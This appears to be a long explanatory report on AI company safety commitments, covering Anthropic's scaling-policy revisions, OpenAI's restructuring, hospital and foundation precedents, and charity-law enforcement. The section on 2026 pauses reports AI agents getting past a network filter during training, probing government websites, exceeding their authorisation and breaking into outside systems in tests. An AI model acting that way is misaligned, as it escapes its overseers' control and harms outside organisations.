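The computing power that OpenAI promised to the Superalignment team would be a much better test. Computing power is scarce, paying customers compete for it, and the company can measure it. If OpenAI published how much the team requested, how much it received and which projects got the rest, the figures would show what happened when safety research and commercial work needed the same machines.

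### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a written promise that would be expensive to keep, then withdrew it and explained why at length. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. Eleven companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

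Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required specified safeguards for any model that could do certain dangerous things. One was giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that could do this needed a set of protections against misuse and theft, called ASL-3. If Anthropic could provide neither those protections nor an equally good temporary substitute, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete it if the protections against theft were inadequate. It also promised to "pause training" of any model at least as capable until that model's security met the standard.

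Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. The old policy also required security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the most advanced models, but the new one only recommends that the industry adopt it.

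Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has the risk of catastrophe under control, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. A single careless rival close behind would therefore release Anthropic from both promises when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

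#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. American politics, it said, had turned against regulation. It also said that one company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the most advanced models. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes the highest of the report's security levels as "currently not possible".

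In the policy itself, Anthropic added its long-standing argument that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put it more bluntly in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Firstpost reported that the company had also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

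So competition is part of Anthropic's own explanation. It remains unclear whether the company feared losing revenue or influence over how others build AI. Both fears would lead to the same decision as long as its influence depends on having a competitive product.

#### How firm the old promise was

A footnote in version 2.2 made the old rule conditional, though Semafor described it as a "binary trigger". Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version had mentioned such an exception only for an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic widened it in the second version.

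The 2026 revision reversed the default. Strict safeguards used to apply unless Anthropic could point to a careless rival, but now the strictest apply only if Anthropic can show that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are careful. The change matters most when little is known about what rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes in the new policy that it will often lack the information to judge whether either condition is met.

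Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would leave it behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they considered the best option.

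They also stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and noted that the old rules had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. They worried most that without the promise Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny that a frank risk report will not.

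Other observers were harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, it did not, because the policy had always allowed revision. But Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct it. Any recruit, customer or official who trusted the company because of that impression was relying on a policy that Anthropic could revise whenever its board agreed.

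#### A series of small changes

Mission dilution is by definition gradual, so the whole series of revisions is more informative than any one of them. The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows movement in both directions:

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longest gap between full tests of a model's dangerous abilities rose from three months to six | New threshold for models that can speed up AI research |
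| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate | Regular public reports on risk, which also cover some models used only inside the company |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report |

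The stricter entries are mostly about disclosure and oversight. The looser entries include the two changes that reduce what Anthropic must do to protect a model or hold it back.

The timing of the May 2025 change looks bad, because Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use and had to meet that standard. The company said the danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first wrote the standard.

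Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently depending on how burdensome caution would be. When it was unsure whether its models had crossed the weapons threshold, it acted as if they had and applied ASL-3, which it says was a reasonable burden. At the higher levels, where the same caution might have required impossible safeguards or a long pause, it changed the rule. An honest company weighing burdens against benefits might do this, but so might one whose commitment to its safety mission was weakening. The pattern shows that the burden affected Anthropic's decision, but not whether the company was concerned about harm to its mission or to its shareholders.

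#### Whether safety and revenue had pulled apart

Anthropic withdrew the promise before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, a situation the company wrote "has not yet arisen". But its models were nearing one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

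If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. This spared Anthropic little work at first, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway and already had the required security in place. The change would matter more later, when a more capable model might have required a pause under the old rules.

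A pause would be expensive but not ruinous. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It had also agreed to spend around $450 billion on computing over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year if the payments are spread evenly. It can't cancel most of those contracts, so it would have to keep paying during a pause. It could still use the machines to serve customers with its existing models, but its growth would slow. Mowshowitz, who examined the prospectus in detail, concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

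The withdrawn promise is therefore better evidence of dilution than the tax form or the closed teams, because the promised safeguard would have cost a lot of money and Anthropic's stated reasons for withdrawing the promise include competition. But the promise concerned a choice that Anthropic expected to face later, and the company could still act better than its policy requires when that choice arrives.

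### Checks on whether companies follow their own rules

A company can fail to follow its rules even if it hasn't weakened them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

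Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably less safe. It deserves credit for reporting a three-day delay that outsiders were unlikely to notice. But it responded to the late tests by doubling the permitted interval, and to the missing margin by dropping the specific figure from the policy. There were technical arguments for both changes, since rushing tests makes them worse and nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Even so, a company that loosens a rule after missing it will have a better compliance record the next year without having become more careful.

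An outside check would be more convincing. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewers look only at whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. The new risk reports need outside review only if they cover a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important material from the public version, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for a review in other cases. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, which outsiders could check far more easily than the quality of its reasoning.

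*OpenAI Report Card* is independent of the company but is a poor substitute for an audit. Its authors had already complained to California's attorney general about OpenAI's board, and they write that it was "never realistic" to expect the company to put its mission first. They graded only OpenAI, so the grades can't show whether it did better or worse than its competitors. A fair audit would set its criteria in advance and apply them to several developers, including some with an ordinary corporate structure.

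### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back work in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it again paused training, along with other work in which its most capable models use software tools. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the second pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

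OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

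Each of these decisions delayed the company relative to its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial pressure always determines what companies do. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In April it added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July the policy stated that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applied. In August it paused some of its training, without any promise requiring it to.

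Most of the pauses, though, followed incidents that had already harmed or alarmed someone outside the company. By then, stopping also made commercial sense, because a second attack would have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. These pauses therefore don't test the argument from incentives, which is about rare dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

The shelved release is a better test, since OpenAI found the problem itself before any customer had used the model. But few businesses would want to buy a model that exceeds its authority, so the commercial cost of holding it back may have been lower than it seems. Most of what the public knows about these decisions also comes from the companies. The announcement and length of a pause don't show how much work stopped or what the company would have earned by carrying on.

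### Four explanations for the same decisions

Even a company's well-documented decision to weaken a safeguard can have several possible explanations. The company's legal form may have failed to protect its mission, competition may have left it little choice, its leaders may have changed their minds about the risks, or the original safeguard may have been a mistake.

Corporate form alone explains little of the pattern. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation, although only Anthropic's legal form requires its directors to weigh a public benefit. Because the two companies reached the same view despite their different structures, a shared pressure is the more likely cause.

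Corporate form may still matter. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which reposted part of TIME's report, notes that Anthropic's chief executive and board approved the new policy unanimously. The policy required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but did not give the trust a veto. The arguments may have convinced the directors, or the structure may have been too weak to produce disagreement. Outsiders would have learned more from a recorded vote against the change than they can from a unanimous one.

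Comparing OpenAI's behaviour before and after it changed its legal form in October 2025 would not isolate the effect of that change. Over the following year, its models also became far more capable and its rivals caught up or overtook it at times, so any change in its behaviour could have come from those developments instead.

Anthropic's account of biological risk shows how people could honestly change their minds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing the theory is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, the company has more powerful models. People who in 2023 expected a clear warning line had reason to rethink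 a policy built around one. But being unable to measure the danger well could have justified a stricter policy as easily as a looser one.

Error is the most forgiving explanation. If Anthropic promised in 2023 to meet standards that no single company can meet, correcting the promise is not a betrayal of its mission. But a company can benefit from this kind of mistake. It gains trust from a strict promise before the promise constrains it, and discovers that the promise was unrealistic when the constraints are about to take effect. This can happen without anyone planning it, and commercial pressure can affect which mistakes a company finds and how quickly it corrects them.

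Internal records from before each decision would help distinguish between these explanations. They could show, for instance, whether staff doubted a safeguard before it became expensive, or whether anyone calculated how much revenue a delay would cost. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. Regulators can use such demands to obtain evidence that the companies would never choose to publish.

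## What happened when hospitals, insurers and other organisations changed form

It is hard to isolate the effects of OpenAI's change in legal form, because it is only one company and its technology and rivals were changing at the same time. American hospitals provide a much larger sample. Since the 1980s, hundreds of government and nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit while others nearby stayed as they were, and researchers can use insurance records to track what happened to the patients.

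Hospitals also fit the theory of contract failure, because patients notice the food and the waiting room but can hardly tell whether a skipped test contributed to a death eight months later.

### Hospitals that became for-profit

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, studied older patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Their data covered 73,503 admissions between 1984 and 1995 to 3,645 hospitals, 133 of which became for-profit. They compared each converting hospital with itself five or more years before the change, used the other hospitals to account for national trends, and adjusted for patients' age, diagnoses and disabilities.

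Patients who entered a hospital one or two years after it converted were nine percentage points more likely to die within a year. This is a very large increase, since about 27% of patients in the whole sample died within a year. The increase had disappeared by the third year after conversion.

Staff numbers followed a similar path. The hospitals cut their wage bills sharply in the year of conversion, had the fewest employees one or two years later, and then hired some back. Their operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, ended up six percentage points higher than before. Picone and his co-authors suggested that new managers had cut skilled staff to raise profits and relented when they saw the results. Disruption from the change of ownership itself seems a less likely explanation, because death rates did not rise at the 81 hospitals that went from for-profit to government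 or nonprofit ownership.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Only about 200 admissions fell in the critical period, so an increase of nine percentage points amounts to roughly 18 extra deaths, and the margin of error runs from about 2 to 17 points. Deaths within six months also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. When the researchers compared hospitals within the same area instead of comparing each one with its own past, the increase was 12 points and part of it lasted beyond the second year.

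Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2007 with 631 that did not, matching the two groups on size, teaching status and region (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Margins grew by 2.2% at the converting hospitals and 0.4% at the others. Death rates hardly moved in either group, and HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reported no difference in standard measures of care. Jha told the Harvard Gazette (*Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014) that a focus on for-profit status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

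Both studies are hard to interpret because hospitals don't convert at random. Most convert after years of losing money. Care might get worse afterwards because the hospital was already declining, or better because the new owner brought cash and competent managers.

In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) used differences in state law to try to separate the effect of for-profit status from the effect of a hospital's existing condition. Some states require the attorney general, a second agency or both to approve a conversion, and some require a certificate that the community needs the change. These requirements make conversion less likely for reasons unrelated to how a particular hospital is doing. If the laws affect patients only by preventing conversions, comparing hospitals under strict and lenient laws isolates the effect of for-profit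 status. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because an attorney general who can block a conversion can also demand promises from hospitals that do convert.

Their working paper covers 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 became for-profit. After converting, those 509 spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, which pays hospitals poorly. They performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery and cut payroll costs. People with business degrees replaced doctors on their boards. Patients were less satisfied, and emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals became busier. Yet the converted hospitals were no more profitable overall, because they paid more tax and received less public money.

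An earlier draft, *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023), also stated that health in the surrounding area worsened. The 2024 version omits that claim from its summary of results. The paper is good evidence that for-profit status changes which patients and services a hospital favours, but not that it causes deaths.

### Why the studies disagree

Joynt and her colleagues suggested that hospitals had come under closer outside scrutiny. In the 1990s outsiders could hardly monitor a hospital's death rate, but by the 2000s a national programme published quality measures and consumer groups campaigned on them. A for-profit owner who knows that patients, insurers and journalists will see the figures has less to gain from cutting care. This explanation fits the theory well, but nobody has tested it by comparing conversions with and without public reporting.

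The length of the follow-up could also matter, since a study that averages several years after conversion might miss an increase in deaths that lasts only two. Where patients die could matter too. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) found no effect on deaths in the hospital but more complications among pneumonia patients, while other research found more deaths after patients had gone home.

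Studies that count deaths among admitted Medicare patients also miss harm to people who are never admitted, including most of those a for-profit hospital has reason to avoid. Medicare patients have insurance, so their care could stay the same at a hospital that turned away the uninsured. Joynt and her colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a fall in charity care. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examined 258 public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018, and found that the number of Medicaid patients fell by nearly 15%, compared with 8.4% for patients as a whole. Neighbouring hospitals appeared to take in the other patients, but not those on Medicaid. The privatised hospitals had belonged to governments, not charities, and some of the new operators were nonprofits, so the result is evidence about private management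 more than about the profit motive alone.

Results can also depend on who does the measuring. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* tracked 429 agencies that send nurses to patients' homes. Three years after a change of owner, their quality ratings had risen by almost half a star, partly because of improvements the agencies reported themselves. The proportion of patients admitted to hospital, which comes from insurance claims, had not changed. Only 60 of the agencies had become for-profit, so the study is evidence about self-reported scores, not about legal form.

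### Blue Cross of California

The hospital studies measure what happens to a service after conversion. Conversion also raises the question of what happens to the wealth a charity has built up, and the best-known American precedent is the conversion of an insurer.

Blue Cross of California had been a nonprofit for more than half a century when it decided to sell shares in a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that it planned to offer the public about 18% of the stock. Blue Cross stayed a nonprofit but moved most of its private insurance business into WellPoint. California law required a nonprofit that became for-profit to give to charity, over time, an amount equal to its value. About 25 companies had already converted and used the proceeds to set up foundations, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

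Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, had to approve any conversion. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, the company first offered $100 million in charitable donations, and Mendoza refused because this was far too little compared with the value the company had accumulated as a charity.

Newspaper reports from the time describe a more gradual negotiation. In April 1994 Mendoza's department asked for at least $100 million in donations that year and at least 40% of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares for a new foundation, which would have let the insurer keep up to 60% of its stake. Blue Cross offered 22.5% of its shares, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994), and agreed to the $100 million two weeks later.

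In the final settlement, Blue Cross handed over all of it, more than $3.2 billion, which was 32 times the first offer reported by Governing. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) describes how the regulator hired independent consultants to help value the company and design the foundations that would receive the money. The consultants could start from the market price of WellPoint's shares, which investors were already trading.

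The money went to two new foundations that make health grants. The California Endowment received an initial $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation $2.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Under a 1995 version of the deal, the endowment would have held only the company's shares, so its value would have risen and fallen with the share price, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) pointed out. The foundations eventually received a mixture of cash and shares, which made them less dependent on the company's success.

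Mendoza's refusal to accept a low price was a clear success for the public, but the settlement dealt with money, not how the insurer behaved. The business continued as a shareholder-owned company and later merged with Anthem, an Indiana insurer, while its public mission passed to two grant-makers in a state where health care cost about $100 billion a year.

### Companies that a foundation controls

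Charitable foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, according to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*. The founder typically gives the shares to the foundation and can't take them back. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) notes that such foundations have no owners or members and are sometimes called "self-owning institutions". OpenAI's present structure is broadly similar.

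*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those that had other kinds of owner. Foundations kept their stakes for longer. The foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment. This is partly because nobody can press a foundation to pay out dividends, and because a foundation never has to divide its shares among heirs.

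These results don't prove that foundation ownership causes longevity. A founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a thriving company than with a failing one, and the foundation's charter usually makes preserving the company its main goal. A company whose owner has that goal will tend to survive longer, whether or not anyone else benefits.

The researchers also had funding from nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The journal article's acknowledgements omitted this, and a *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added it. The funding is a reason to want independent confirmation, but not a reason to dismiss findings that rest on ownership records and company accounts.

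The 2018 study was about time horizons, not profits. Other research has found that foundation-owned companies earn respectable profits. Their caution with debt protects the companies but not necessarily their customers, because a company that borrows very little can still sell a dangerous product.

### How far the comparisons carry over

Researchers can study hospital safety because patient deaths are common enough to measure changes in the death rate. But suppose a change of legal form doubled an AI company's chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1% to 2% a year. Its chance of going ten years without one would fall only from 90% to 82%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled.

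Detecting the change earlier requires measuring something that comes before an accident, such as the number of safety staff or the time they get for testing. The hospital results make staffing a sensible place to start. But Picone and his colleagues could check the staff cuts against deaths, whereas nobody can yet check whether an AI company with half as many testers is more dangerous, or by how much.

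A struggling hospital that finds an investor can repair its buildings and hire better managers, and its patients may be safer. OpenAI, by contrast, was growing quickly when it restructured, and it wanted capital mainly to build more capable models, which could make an accident worse. Most hospital conversions also give investors control, whereas the OpenAI Foundation still appoints OpenAI Group's directors. The hospital evidence is therefore most relevant to the December 2024 plan that OpenAI abandoned. It applies less directly to Anthropic, which was never a charity.

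The Blue Cross case is a useful guide to valuing a charity's stake, although OpenAI had no public share price for valuers to start from. It is of little use for questions of safety. A well-funded foundation can pay for clinics to treat some of the poor patients an insurer stops covering, but no grants could make up for an AI catastrophe. In OpenAI's case, the power to stop a release therefore matters more than the size of the endowment.

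Denmark's foundations are the closest parallel to OpenAI's current structure, but their main purpose is to preserve a company, while the OpenAI Foundation's mission could require it to restrain its company at great expense. Stable ownership and long survival don't show that a foundation would do that. Novo Nordisk's foundation also doesn't have to restrain its company alone, because drug regulators must approve a medicine before the company can sell it.

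## Charitable purpose and who may enforce it

A charity's assets must be used for its stated purpose even if the charity sells its business or changes its legal form. The directors can spend, invest or exchange those assets, but whatever they receive in return must be used for the same purpose. If a lifeboat charity sold its boats to a ferry company for their full value of $5 million, it would have to spend the money on sea rescue or something close to it. The directors couldn't share the money among themselves or sell the boats to the ferry company for only $1 million.

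Blue Cross of California had to satisfy the same rule when it gave $3.2 billion to two health foundations. Under this rule, OpenAI's nonprofit could exchange its rights over the business only for something of equal value, and only if it could still pursue its mission afterwards. Someone needed the power to enforce both conditions against the directors.

### Why enforcement falls to attorneys general

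The people a charity exists to help are usually a large and changing group, and most of them will never know if its directors break their duties. If each of them could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers. Under American law, the attorney general is therefore mainly responsible for enforcing those duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

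Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, thus acts for about eight billion people, though only Delaware's voters elect her. Her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, is likewise elected only by his state's voters. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists a promise that OpenAI would stay in California among the concessions he had won. That promise keeps the company within reach of the state's charity supervisors. It also keeps jobs and tax revenue in the state, which benefits Californians but not the rest of humanity.

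### From notice to lawsuit

California's main statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, covers charities that hold assets or operate in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere, like OpenAI. They must register with the attorney general and file yearly financial reports, so the office has some information before a problem arises. Delaware has no comparable register, and its attorney general relies more on her general role as the beneficiaries' representative.

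A review can start with a formal notice from the charity or with a news report. Jennings opened hers on 9 October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans, eleven weeks before the company published its proposal.

California's Act lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purpose, and order people to answer questions under oath and produce records. Reading the records of a company as complicated as OpenAI takes expertise that a state office may not have. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis to support her director of fraud and consumer protection in talks with OpenAI.

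If the officials dislike what they find, they negotiate with the charity and can tell it which terms would avoid a lawsuit. A charity in a hurry has good reason to listen. OpenAI was in a hurry because SoftBank could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Even a lawsuit that the states eventually lost could have delayed the deal longer than investors would wait.

If the talks succeed, the attorney general issues a statement of non-objection, meaning the office will not oppose the transaction as long as the charity keeps to the agreed conditions. OpenAI's lawyers have since said that both states approved the recapitalisation, but no judge has ruled that it was lawful or that the price was fair.

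If the talks fail, or the charity later breaks its commitments, the attorney general can ask a court to block a transaction, recover assets or remove directors. California's attorney general has sought to remove directors from at least two other charities, Wounded Warriors Support Group and Help Hospitalized Veterans. The state's Act allows ten years to bring a claim on a charity's behalf, far longer than a private plaintiff usually gets.

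### How the review changed OpenAI's plan

Members of the public had no obvious way to challenge the December 2024 proposal in court, so they wrote to the attorneys general, who could. In April 2025, besides the petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, these officials received an open letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers.

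OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control but that the caps on investors' profits would end. A week later, the campaigners sent the attorneys general a second letter. OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan to California in a letter of 15 May.

Jennings spent the following months trying to ensure that the safety mission took priority over the business's financial interests, that the nonprofit stayed in control, and that it received fair treatment in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI disclosed the revised terms in September, and by 28 October both states had agreed not to object. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the business's directors and, through its Safety and Security Committee, to stop a release.

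Jennings attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, had acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states. Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were also adding pressure, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But the attorneys general could certainly have sued, while a donor's right to sue was in doubt and the campaigners had none.

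In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaign called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

The OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion in OpenAI Group. In January 2025 the press had reported that it would receive about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this would have been 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation, or 9% at the higher valuation OpenAI was then discussing with investors. The final percentage was well above both of these, but most of the increase in dollars came from the company's rising value.

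The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps, so the stake is less generous than it looks beside its previous shareholding, which Reuters had put at about 2% in 2023.

The value of that right depends on how high the caps were, which OpenAI has never fully disclosed. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, puts the cap for the original capped-profit company at "north of $250 billion". Microsoft could take up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on its next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. The last of those ceilings was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, so Microsoft's potential claim ahead of the nonprofit would have grown each year. If the increases compounded, that ceiling would have reached about $149 billion in January 2029.

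An invented example shows why valuers could reasonably disagree. Suppose investors are entitled to the first $300 billion of profits and the charity to everything after that. The business will earn either $200 billion over its lifetime or, if it succeeds spectacularly, $5 trillion. The charity can keep its claim or exchange it for 26% of all the profits. The table gives the average value of each choice, weighted by the chance of each outcome:

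| Chance of earning $5 trillion | Claim on everything above $300 billion | 26% of all profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $47 billion | $64 billion |
| 2% | $94 billion | $77 billion |
| 10% | $470 billion | $177 billion |

The charity gains from the exchange if spectacular success has a 1% chance but loses if the chance is 2%, and no accountant can determine which figure is correct. At 10%, the charity gives up more than half the value of its claim.

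The real exchange was better for the charity than the example, because the OpenAI Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That is roughly the outcome in which the old claim would have been worth most. OpenAI says that the stake and the warrant together position the nonprofit to be the largest long-term beneficiary of its success, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

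Not For Private Gain also objected that the warrant gives the charity's directors a financial reason to favour speed, including when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The warrant depends on OpenAI's valuation rising tenfold within 15 years, from about $500 billion to around $5 trillion.

Moelis analysed the transaction for Delaware, but Jennings's announcement gives neither a valuation nor a method, so the public has to trust that the states' advisers calculated correctly. Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to decide that OpenAI should not sell it at all. Not For Private Gain says the new terms also took away that freedom, which had no market price.

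### Who else may go to court

A charity's own directors can sue if their colleagues break their duties. Until 1964, California generally left enforcement to the attorney general. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, decided that year, a group of trustees wanted to stop their college from giving up osteopathy for conventional medicine. The California Supreme Court let them sue because they had a "sufficient special interest" in the charity. It reasoned that an attorney general cannot watch every charity, and that a handful of trustees would not swamp the college with lawsuits as the general public might.

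Donors' right to enforce a charitable purpose is less clear. The traditional view is that donors give up control of a gift once they make it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can no more stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company than a parent can choose a grown child's career.

California courts have made exceptions that let donors sue to enforce conditions on their gifts. In a 2005 case, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery to support basic research. The university took the money but failed to appoint anyone who met the terms, and an appeal court let the donor sue. Under the terms of the gift, the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, not back to the donor.

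Legal scholars have moved in the same direction. The second edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, expressly denied donors the right to sue. The third, from 2012, says that the person who creates a charitable trust may enforce it. But a donor creates a trust only by giving money for a specific purpose, for example by giving a hospital $1 million for medical research rather than for whatever it needs.

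### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He sued in August 2024, by which time he owned a direct competitor, xAI. He mainly argued that his donations had created a charitable trust with two conditions: OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and it would make its technology open source, meaning free for anyone to use and adapt. He said Altman and Brockman had broken both.

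#### The rulings before trial

Musk's complaint eventually contained 26 claims. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed three that he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because, as a former director and donor, he had no standing to recover money for the charity. She left some competition claims for a possible second phase. By early 2026, four claims against OpenAI remained for the first trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud, which involves breaking a duty of trust without necessarily intending to deceive. Microsoft faced a claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties.

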